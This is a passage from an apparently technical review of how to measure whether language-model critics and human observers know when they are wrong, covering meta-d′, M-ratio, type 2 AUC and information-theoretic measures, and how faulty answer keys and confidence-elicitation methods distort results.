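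Meta-d′ and M-ratio also have different uses. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers with a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their confidence is equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only the first uses all the evidence it has. Meta-d′ is more useful for deciding which verdicts to recheck. A developer might look at the M-ratio, because a low value suggests that the critic's confidence could improve even if its ability to find errors stayed the same.

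### A critic's verdict as a two-choice task

Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two kinds of item and two possible responses, such as deciding whether a pattern tilts left or right. A question like "Who makes this bus?" doesn't have this structure, so scoring a generator's confidence in its own answers requires other measures.

A critic's task has this structure, with correct and wrong answers as the items and "right" and "wrong" as the responses. If the critic also rates its confidence in each verdict, a researcher has everything the fit requires, even when the answers are essays or proofs. This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

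The critic's d′ measures how well it distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones, and its M-ratio measures how much of that ability its confidence reflects. A critic could be good at finding errors but have confidence that barely indicates which of its verdicts are unreliable, while a mediocre critic could have confidence as informative as its evidence allows. Either critic could also have a strong bias. Critic A, for example, has an M-ratio of 1 even though it flags 40% of correct answers.

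But the critic must report its confidence separately from its verdict. Suppose it gives only a probability that the answer is wrong, and a researcher counts anything over 50% as a flag and treats the distance from 50% as confidence. Verdict and confidence then come from the same number, so if the signal detection model's assumptions hold, the M-ratio will be 1 however well the critic can judge its own verdicts. Any departure from 1 will reflect the shape of the distributions.

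### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. GPT-5 reasoned at its default medium effort, and DeepSeek ran without its reasoning mode. In each task, the models had to choose between two labels rather than review an answer.

In the first task, the model read a sentence or fragment and decided whether its sentiment was positive or negative. In the second, it decided whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In the third, the researchers had deleted a "the" from half of the sentences, and the model had to say whether one was missing. This task is the closest to a critic's work. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply as their answer, and each sentence began a new conversation. Each model completed 20,000 trials on sentiment and 10,000 on each of the other tasks.

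| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
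| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were below 1, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence reflected much but not all of the evidence behind their answers. With so many trials, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so Servajean and Servajean also checked whether each difference exceeded a small margin. GPT-5 clearly had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the first two tasks. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to pass this check.

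GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had similar M-ratios on all three tasks, but their type 2 AUCs varied widely. DeepSeek's type 2 AUC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words. Across the nine results, type 2 AUC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral's M-ratio was 0.90 on sentiment but 0.69 on missing words, so a model's M-ratio on one task may not predict its M-ratio on another.

In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher type 2 AUC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 to 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 to 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to illustrate the problem. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. The correction therefore matters most when d′ differs widely, as it would if a researcher compared a critic's confidence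 on easy and hard problems.

Differences in d′ explain only part of the variation in type 2 AUC. GPT-5's score dropped by 0.10 from sentiment to missing words. An unbiased ideal observer with the same d′ values and fine-grained confidence would drop by only 0.03, from 0.92 to 0.89. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how GPT-5 used the confidence scale. The models used all five levels only on the sentiment task, and the many tied ratings on the other tasks lower type 2 AUC.

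Mistral's result on missing words shows why the choice of measure matters. Its M-ratio of 0.69 suggests that its confidence ratings reflected a good part of the available evidence. But its type 2 AUC was 0.55, so anyone using those ratings to decide which answers to recheck would have done little better than chance. An unbiased ideal observer with the same d′ could have reached an AUC of about 0.70.

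Servajean and Servajean tested only whether the ratings predict accuracy. They make no claim about whether the models monitor themselves the way people do.

### Thresholds under stated risk

A judge can also use its uncertainty by demanding more evidence before it gives an answer that would have serious consequences if wrong. To test this, Servajean and Servajean repeated the three tasks without confidence ratings and told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. They did this for each answer in turn and compared the results with those from a prompt that mentioned no risk.

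GPT-5 moved its criterion, c, in the appropriate direction every time. On the missing-word task, c was −1.43 with a warning about one answer, −0.03 with no warning and 0.77 with a warning about the other. The shift between the two warnings was 1.6 to 2.2 units, depending on the task. For the other models it was 0.2 to 0.7, and in two cases a warning made no significant difference.

If a model responded to a warning by switching some of its answers at random, its sensitivity (d′) would fall. In 19 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not change significantly, which suggests that the models mostly changed their answers where the evidence was weak. But an instruction meant to move the threshold sometimes changed sensitivity too, as with the misinformation warnings that Kanaan and colleagues tested. For example, GPT-5's d′ on missing words differed by about 40% between one of the warnings and the other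 two conditions.

### How well M-ratio removes the influence of d′

If the M-ratio measures self-knowledge alone, it should stay the same when the task gets easier or when the judge becomes more confident overall. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested this for 17 measures on six large human datasets, all from two-choice perception tasks such as deciding whether a display contains more X's or O's.

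Rahnev first checked that the measures respond to self-knowledge by lowering the confidence ratings on some right answers and raising them on some wrong ones. Scores on all 17 measures fell. In one dataset, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when the change affected 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when it affected 6%.

The next table shows how much four of the measures changed when the task became easier and when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people appear more confident. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

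| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

Dividing by d′ removed most of the dependence on difficulty, though it slightly overcorrected, so the M-ratio tended to be lower on easier tasks. Subtracting d′ worked much less well. The M-ratio also rose somewhat with overall confidence, which is a concern if some language models give high ratings to nearly everything.

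These effect sizes are scaled by the spread of human scores, so they don't show how much an AI critic's M-ratio would change. With 10,000 trials per model, even a small dependence on d′ could produce a statistically significant difference in M-ratio between two critics with equal metacognitive efficiency.

The threshold for the main judgment seemed to have little effect on the 17 measures, whose correlations with the size of the bias ranged from −0.04 to 0.21. But this result came from only ten people who rated their confidence as high or low, and Rahnev calls it preliminary. Critics that reject more than half of all correct answers may well have stronger biases than those people did.

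*METASIGNAL* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Rahnev's main results with new software. It used the same six datasets, so it confirms the calculations but does not extend them beyond human perception.

### Small d′, rare mistakes and unequal spreads

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, so it becomes unstable when d′ is small. If sampling error adds 0.15 to meta-d′, the M-ratio rises by less than 0.08 when d′ is 2 but by 0.5 when d′ is 0.3. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1. This excludes critics working on problems at the edge of their ability, whose self-knowledge would be among the most useful to measure.

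Fleming and Lau suggest taking the logarithm of the M-ratio, which reduces the influence of extreme values, or using the difference between meta-d′ and d′. Rahnev's results count against relying on the difference alone. When performance is very low, he advises checking it alongside an uncorrected measure such as type 2 AUC, because the two err in opposite directions as difficulty changes. A result that holds on both is unlikely to be a side effect of d′.

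Meta-d′ can also be unreliable for very accurate critics. Barrett and colleagues found that it becomes unstable when the rates in the fit are close to 0 or 1. They recommend using it only when the shares of high-confidence verdicts and the fitted ideal observer's hit and false-alarm rates are all between 0.05 and 0.95. The code reviewers that Farrag tested missed about 1% of buggy programs. A critic with that miss rate would pass about five of 500 buggy programs, far too few to estimate how often it is confident when it misses a bug.

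More trials can help. Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 for the sentiment task because d′ was above 3, after testing the method on simulated data with a similar d′. They used *HMeta-d*, a Bayesian version of the method that gives a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate. Even with 10,000 trials, the range for Mistral's M-ratio on missing words was 0.58 to 0.81. Ranjan and colleagues simulated 800 judgments by an ideal observer, whose true M-ratio is 1, and got an estimate of 0.955. A difference of a few hundredths between two critics on a test of that size would therefore mean little.

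The assumption of equal spreads is harder to deal with. Cacioli found unequal spreads in every condition tested on small language models, and these can look like a difference in self-knowledge. If the evidence varies more for wrong answers than for correct ones, a critic's confidence may seem more informative for flags than for passes even though it treats both the same way. Conversely, Maniscalco and Lau showed with simulations that a model with equal spreads but different self-knowledge for each response can produce ratings that look like the result of unequal spreads.

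Confidence ratings alone therefore cannot show which explanation is correct. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal spreads unless a researcher can measure them independently, by changing the base rate or the payoffs and recording how the hit and false-alarm rates change. Researchers could try this with critics by varying the stated penalty for a mistake. This would work only if the instructions did not change sensitivity, and for GPT-5 they sometimes did.

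### M-ratio as a default

Despite these faults, Rahnev concludes that the M-ratio is still a good default, because none of the other 16 measures clearly does better. Some depend more on difficulty or overall confidence, and one is much noisier. Three others perform about as well. The most promising is meta-noise, which estimates how much random error enters between the decision and the confidence rating. It falls slightly as overall confidence rises, while the M-ratio increases, so Rahnev suggests using both when confidence levels differ. He expects measures of this kind to replace the M-ratio eventually.

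The M-ratio is less suitable for ranking individual people. When 70 people took the same test on several days, the M-ratio's day-to-day reliability was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with 400 trials a day, compared with 0.84 for d′. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person for comparing individuals and at least 100 for comparing conditions within the same people. Both numbers are easy to reach with a language model if there are enough answers to score against a reliable key.

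Rahnev also warns against assuming that an M-ratio below 1 means evidence was lost between the decision and the confidence rating, or that one above 1 means evidence was gained. Mixing easy and hard items, for example, can raise the M-ratio. This problem is especially relevant to AI because natural sentences, programs and proofs vary in difficulty, whereas psychologists can show every participant patterns of the same difficulty. A judge that is more confident on easy items can score higher even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right judgments from its wrong ones among items of equal difficulty. Servajean and Servajean's sentences presumably varied in difficulty too, so their M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may be somewhat too high.

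## Measures for open-ended answers, and the effect of faulty answer keys

Meta-d′ suits a critic's verdicts of right or wrong, but many tests of whether language models know when they are wrong use open-ended questions. The model writes a name, a number or a paragraph, and researchers compare its confidence with whether the answer was right.

### Why the M-ratio fails without a choice

A model asked "Who makes this bus?" doesn't choose between two responses, so it has no type 1 d′ to compare with meta-d′. A researcher can still make the fitting program run by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item, the upper and lower halves of the confidence scale as the two responses, and the distance from the middle of the scale as the confidence rating. Cacioli (2026) used the M-ratio this way in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and explained in the second why it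 fails.

Suppose confidence in right answers follows a bell curve centred at d/2 and confidence in wrong answers follows one centred at −d/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Splitting the scale in the middle gives a d′ of d. The finer confidence levels within each half come from the same two curves, so the fitted meta-d′ is also d. The M-ratio is therefore 1 both when d is 0.5 and the type 2 AUC is 0.64, and when d is 3 and the AUC is 0.98.

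With real data the M-ratio differs from 1, mainly because the two curves have different spreads. Cacioli found that ranking by M-ratio and ranking by the ratio of the spreads gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95), so the apparent differences in self-knowledge were mostly differences in the shape of the distributions.

### Measures that need only confidence and correctness

The type 2 AUC works for any task, because it requires only a confidence and a mark for each answer. Another option is type 2 d′:

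type 2 d′ = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses type 2 d′ with pairs of questions, where one asks for a fact and the other tests whether the model can tell what it knows. The paper treats a score of 0 as chance, about 1 as moderate, and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect.

The objection that Barrett and colleagues raised to this formula is weaker for free-form answers, because no verdict threshold cuts the distributions in two, but unequal spreads are still a problem. After correcting the data, Cacioli found that the spread for wrong answers was between 0.78 and 1.18 times the spread for right ones. At a ratio of 0.78, a model's type 2 d′ would be 1.3 if half its wrong answers counted as high confidence, but about 1.7 if only 5% did.

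A third measure avoids bell curves altogether. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, asks how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The uncertainty of an outcome with probability p is its entropy, in bits:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of correctness is 1 bit when an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The mutual information between correctness and confidence is the entropy before seeing the confidence minus the average entropy after seeing it. Dividing the mutual information by the initial entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that the confidence removes, which Dayan calls meta-I₂ᵣ.

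Dayan works through the mutual information for a person who judged whether a faint striped patch tilted left or right:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 415 | 5 | 420 |
| Low confidence | 440 | 138 | 578 |
| Total | 855 | 143 | 998 |

The person was right 85.7% of the time overall, 98.8% of the time with high confidence and 76.1% with low confidence. The entropies are 0.593, 0.093 and 0.793 bits, so

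information = 0.593 − (420/998) × 0.093 − (578/998) × 0.793 ≈ 0.094 bits

meta-I₂ᵣ = 0.094 / 0.593 ≈ 0.16

The same table gives a type 2 AUC of 0.73 and a type 2 d′ of about 1.8. All three numbers are computed from the same ratings, although they look very different.

Unlike meta-d′, the information measure increases with finer confidence ratings. If a critic can reliably tell verdicts that are 80% likely to be right from those that are 90% likely, merging them into one level loses information. But splitting a small sample into many levels also inflates the measure by chance. Researchers estimate this excess by shuffling the ratings among the answers and recalculating the measure, then subtract it from the original value.

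*Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which tests the approach on people matching faces, describes it as free of parametric assumptions and of bias. Without such assumptions, though, the measure doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. If the person in Dayan's example had swapped "high" and "low", the information would still be 0.094 bits, but the type 2 AUC would drop from 0.73 to 0.27. Researchers should therefore also check that accuracy rises with confidence.

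### What counts as a good score

Even an ideal observer can have a low information score, so a score of 0.16 isn't necessarily poor. By Dayan's figures, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and its confidence removes 0.052 of the 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether it is right, or about 6%.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, worked out how informative a judge's confidence can be in two-choice tasks. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. Its confidence is most informative if it is correctly certain on 40% of the items, guesses on the other 60%, and reports which answers are guesses. Half the guesses are right, but the judge can't tell which, so its confidence removes only 0.28 bits, or 32% of the uncertainty. If the judge has the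 same confidence in every answer, its confidence removes none.

Meyen and colleagues therefore propose relative metainformation, which places the observed information on a scale from 0 for the worst case to 1 for the best at that level of accuracy. In their example of 400 judgments at 70% accuracy, the confidence carries 0.14 bits, which is 16% of the uncertainty about which judgments are correct and half the maximum possible at that accuracy. The M-ratio for the same data is 1.8, better than the ideal observer of signal detection theory, because the confidence is closer to a mixture of knowing and guessing than the theory's bell curves allow. This could matter for critics, since a model may be reliable on some facts and at chance on others.

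The two-choice limit doesn't apply to free-form answers. A guess at an obscure name is almost always wrong, so a model that flagged its guesses could in principle remove nearly all the uncertainty about which of its answers are right. But free-form questions have no d′ to measure how much information the model had. The available measures can therefore show how useful a model's confidence is, but not how well the model uses the information it has.

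Dividing by entropy only partly corrects for this. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a version of Dayan's measure, warns that the score is not fully independent of accuracy. The score is also undefined when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because the entropy is then zero.

### A finding that changed with the measure and the answer key

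Cacioli tested four small open-weight models: the base Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven sampling temperatures, for 224,000 answers in all. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, so the models did not have to report a number.

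The second version replaced the M-ratio with Dayan's measure, which reversed the main comparison between models. On TriviaQA, Mistral had the lowest accuracy (42.7%) but the most informative confidence (a score of 0.328), while Gemma had the highest accuracy (60.0%) and the least informative confidence (0.143). Ranking the four models by information on this dataset gave the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. On Natural Questions, Mistral again had the highest information score and Gemma the lowest, but the two Llama models swapped places.

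Cacioli cautioned that this pattern may have a simple explanation. A weak model makes many blatant errors, which tend to have low confidence, while a stronger model's remaining errors are near misses that are hard to tell from right answers. The pattern could then appear even if the models monitored themselves equally well.

In the third version, also from July 2026, Cacioli reported a more basic problem. The automatic scorer required an exact or very close match to an answer on a list, so it often rejected a right answer set in a longer sentence. It had rejected 53% of one model's answers that people judged correct, and 26% of another's. Cacioli rescored the data by also accepting answers that contained a listed one.

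The models' ranking by information was no longer the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. The rank correlation between the two went from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. Cacioli attributes most of the original pattern to a scorer that penalised the wordiest model, Mistral. Mistral's information score fell by 0.12 to 0.14 in each of the four subjects that both versions report, while every other model's score changed by less than 0.03. If Mistral's longer answers also had lower average probabilities, the scorer's mistakes would have fallen mostly on low-confidence answers and made Mistral's confidence look more informative than it was.

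Several other results held up, some in a changed form:

- The models still differed in how informative their confidence was, by a factor of about two, and Gemma's was the least informative on both sets of questions.
- Confidence was still more informative in some subjects than in others. Science and technology was the weakest subject for every model after rescoring. The second version had called arts and literature the strongest, but it had left popular culture and sport out of the comparison.
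- Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 still lowered accuracy while leaving the information score nearly flat for three models. The exception was the base version of Llama, whose score varied by 0.10.
- The spreads for right and wrong answers still differed between models.

The link between information and practical benefit became stronger. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence raised the base Llama model's accuracy by 26 points, from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma's by 17 points, from 62.7% to 80.1%. The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by information, though two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24. Type 2 AUC also ranked the models in that order, so the more elaborate information measure added nothing to the comparison.

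Even the corrected figures are provisional. When people checked a further 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new scorer still rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The data for three of the four models came from Cacioli's earlier study, which found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The same scoring mistakes probably affected that study's figures too, including the unusually high sensitivity reported for Mistral.

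### How a faulty key changes a critic's scores

Researchers score critics against answer keys too, and the two kinds of mistake in a key have different effects. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, a critic that catches the error gets a false alarm. Let m be the share of answers marked correct that are really wrong. If the critic flags those at its usual hit rate, then

measured F = (1 − m)F + mH

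If 10% of the answers marked correct are actually wrong, a critic that flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones will have a measured false-alarm rate of 13.5%, nearly three times its true rate. Its d′ appears to be 2.4 instead of 2.9, and its criterion moves from 0.18 to −0.09, so a critic that is slightly reluctant to flag answers looks slightly too ready to flag them. Measured d′ falls further for better critics, and even a perfect critic would have a measured false-alarm rate of 10%. This effect occurred in practice with Farrag's test programs, where false rejections fell after the labels were rechecked.

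When the key marks right answers as wrong, the measured hit rate falls instead. If 18.4% of the answers marked wrong were right, as in Cacioli's last check, the same critic would appear to catch only 74% of wrong answers, and someone might conclude that it was too lenient.

Faulty answer keys also distort measures of confidence. When a critic is rightly sure of an error missing from the key, its verdict is scored as a confident mistake. This lowers its type 2 AUC and makes its self-knowledge look worse than it is.

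A key can also be accurate but for a different question from the one the critic was asked. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged the answers against the originals.

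The key recorded whether an answer had adopted the planted falsehood, but the judges were told to flag any factual error. On the 275 questions that passed every quality check, the judges flagged 83% of the answers that had adopted the falsehood and 19% of those that had not. The key counted the 19% as false alarms. One person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in two the key was wrong, and one was unclear.

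In one of the 22, an answer about accounting for leases avoided the planted claim but credited a rule change to the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source attributed it to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a separate body. Grok correctly flagged the answer, but under the answer key this counted as a mistake.

The review's sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample, finding none in 25 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 12%. Most of the apparent false alarms, 176 of 209, concerned responses that declined to answer or reported a conflict in the evidence. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that some of these count as errors only on a strict reading of the sources.

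Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of Ministral's apparent false alarms on ProcessBench and found that 41 were genuine false alarms rather than detections of real errors. This share evidently depends on the critic and the answer key, so a reported false-alarm rate needs to be checked by hand before it is used as evidence of a critic's threshold.

### How researchers obtain the confidence

Even with a perfect answer key, the score depends on how the confidence ratings were obtained. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

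Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of the questions where it did so. Ratings still clustered around certain values when the scale was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the ratings were multiples of five, compared with the 20% expected if the models had used every value equally. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the range.

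Ratings bunched at a few values can still carry a good deal of information about which answers are right. The type 2 AUC ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. But bunching makes calibration scores unstable. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge questions, the same ratings gave an expected calibration error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

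Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model had a higher M-ratio than on the standard scale. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. This evidence is weak because Cacioli's objection applies to it. The study calculates both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness by confidence, and one of its three question sets asked for free-form answers to mathematics problems. The improvement in calibration also mostly disappears with bins of equal size, where GPT-5.2's calibration error on general knowledge fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The finding that models bunch their ratings depends on neither measure.

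The probabilities a model assigns to its words give a finer scale, but Cacioli notes that they partly measure how fluent an answer is and that many commercial models don't reveal them. A researcher can instead ask the same question several times and use the agreement among the answers as the confidence score. This needs only the model's outputs, but it takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high score for a wrong answer.

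### Turning open questions into choices

Another approach is to change the questions so that a signal detection model fits. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with the DMC framework in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*. They took multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, on subjects including mathematics, medicine and business ethics, and paired each correct option with each wrong one. They presented every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first option would not distort the results.

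The model picks an option and gives a confidence, which the researchers sort into levels. From these they calculate a version of the M-ratio, but their fitting method minimises squared differences instead of maximising likelihood, and it requires accuracy to rise with every confidence level. It also keeps the ideal observer's threshold fixed at c, whereas Maniscalco and Lau fix its position relative to the distributions. This last difference could matter for a model that strongly prefers one option.

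The table gives the average scores over the eight test sets. In the second method, the model gives several candidate answers and its confidence in each. In the third, the researchers sample several answers and measure how well the answers agree.

| Model | States a confidence | Proposes several candidates | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
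| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The stronger models scored higher with every method, but the method mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-3.5 scored 0.60 with repeated answers, while GPT-4 scored 0.36 when it stated its confidence. A low score for stated confidence may therefore reflect a poor way of asking rather than a lack of information in the model. Combinations of model and method that scored higher also did better on a separate test of when to decline a question.

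Wang and colleagues argue that the framework separates self-monitoring from ability because its scores barely changed between test sets. For GPT-3.5, the scores' standard deviation across the eight sets was less than 1% of their average, compared with 26% to 73% for AUC, calibration error and the Brier score. Stable scores are good evidence for this claim only if self-monitoring is equally good in mathematics, medicine and ethics. But the confidence of Cacioli's models was much more informative in some subjects than in others, and Mistral's M-ratio varied from task to task in the tests by Servajean and Servajean.

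The steadiness of the scores is also surprising on statistical grounds. GPT-3.5's scores for stated confidence in the DMC tests all fell between 0.319 and 0.328, whereas even 10,000 trials gave only a rough estimate of Mistral's M-ratio on missing words. Even if the framework separates ability from self-monitoring well, its scores would still be subject to sampling error, so it needs an independent test before their steadiness counts strongly in its favour.

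## What is known about how people monitor their own errors

Psychologists have long asked whether monitoring one's own errors is a separate ability or part of being good at the task. If they were the same skill, an AI critic's accuracy would also show how far to trust its confidence.

Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, had people judge two unrelated properties of images. People who monitored themselves well on one task usually did so on the other, but skill at one task did not predict skill at the other. So good eyesight can't explain why some people monitored themselves better on both.

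*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* (2022) found almost no correlation between self-monitoring and accuracy on either a memory task (−0.03) or a learning task (0.06). But self-monitoring on the two tasks correlated at 0.37. These estimates are rough, and the true correlation with memory accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.22.

Brain damage can also separate the ability to answer correctly from the ability to tell which answers are correct. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, give the example of blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex. Some people with blindsight can classify what is in front of them well above chance, but have little idea which of their answers are right.

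### How far the ability carries across tasks

If self-monitoring is a general ability, people who are good at it in one kind of task should be good at it in others. Early results conflicted. A meta-analysis of 19 experiments found that the average correlation in self-monitoring ability was 0.55 between perceptual tasks, but only 0.09 between perceptual and memory tasks. Many of the experiments were small, and some compared tasks with different formats.

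In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tested 181 young adults on four tasks. Every question had two options, and participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after answering. The tasks were to remember which words had been paired, answer general knowledge questions, decide which of two circles held more dots, and add up the numbers in a string such as 7A5N2 while keeping track of its letters (the answer is 14AN).

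The next table shows how strongly people's M-ratios correlated between tasks. M-ratio is the share of the available evidence that a person's confidence reflects. The hierarchical model estimates everyone's M-ratio together and accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate, while the simple method calculates each person's M-ratio separately and treats it as exact.

| Pair of tasks | Hierarchical model | Simple correlation |
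|---|---|---|
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Dots and number strings | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Word pairs and number strings | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| General knowledge and number strings | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | 0.10 |

In the hierarchical model, every correlation except the last was clearly above zero. With the simple method, only the two largest were significant. Most of the difference probably comes from noise, because each person answered only 40 questions per task. Rahnev found that with 50 trials, scores from two halves of the same person's data correlated at only about 0.42, averaged over 17 measures. At that level of reliability, a true correlation of 0.65 would appear as about 0.27, close to the 0.25 in the table. The other correlations in the table are also roughly equal to the values this calculation gives,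 or somewhat lower.

Mazancieux and colleagues had planned a different analysis and chose the hierarchical model after collecting the data, so their result needed replication. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* (2023) provides a replication in which the hierarchical analysis was planned in advance. In this study, 304 people aged 18 to 83 played an online game with two tasks, recognising shapes they had just seen and judging whether a display held more red or more blue shapes. The correlation in M-ratio between the two tasks was 0.60, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.79.

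Other recent results give less support to a general ability. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* tested 473 people and found a correlation of only 0.09 between their M-ratios on two tasks. Noise in the individual scores may again partly explain the low correlation. *Intention offloading* (2024) found that M-ratio correlated between two perceptual tasks but not with any measure from a memory task.

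These studies support some ability shared across tasks, especially similar ones, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method of analysis. People's overall level of confidence is easier to measure and seems more consistent, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two tasks in the study of 473 people. Someone who gives high confidence ratings on one task will therefore probably give them on another, whether or not the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

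Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the shared ability may partly be skill at noticing how hard a question is. The number of dots in each circle gives an obvious clue to difficulty, and people broadly agree on which facts are obscure. They agree less about which word pairs are hard to remember, which could explain the weak correlation between word pairs and dots. If so, a high M-ratio may reflect knowledge about the questions as much as insight into one's own thinking.

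### Typical M-ratios

Human averages are often near or below 1, the value for an ideal observer, but they vary so much between tasks that no single figure is typical.

| Study | Average M-ratio, perception | Average M-ratio, memory |
|---|---|---|
| *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* (2014) | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* (2023) | 0.55 | 1.07 |

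One of the two studies found a higher M-ratio for perception than for memory, and the other found the reverse. The 2014 estimate for memory is imprecise because it came from 38 people whose accuracy ranged from 49% to 87%, and the M-ratio is unstable for anyone close to chance. But the gap between the perception estimates, 1.08 and 0.55, is too large to be explained by sampling error, so the tasks themselves must have made a difference. Mazancieux and colleagues also found higher M-ratios for both of their memory tasks than for judging dots.

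One proposed reason for the higher values in memory is that people search their memory harder when they believe they know the answer. When they give up early, they are more likely to be wrong, and they know they gave up, so their low confidence is well founded. They have no comparable choice about how hard to look at a brief display of dots.

### Catching a mistake after answering

People often realise they have made a mistake just after making it. This is hard to explain with the simplest signal detection model, in which the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence. If the evidence favours the left-hand option, the person answers "left", and their confidence in that answer can drop to 50% but no lower, so they would have no reason to think "right" was the better answer.

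*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews the evidence that people keep processing information after they respond. In many models of quick decisions, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Under time pressure, misleading early evidence can reach the threshold and trigger a wrong answer. Later evidence tends to favour the correct option, so it supports right answers and contradicts wrong ones.

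In one experiment, people moved a handle toward one of two targets to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people still sometimes changed direction partway. They switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. They must have been using information they had seen before moving but had not yet used in their decision.

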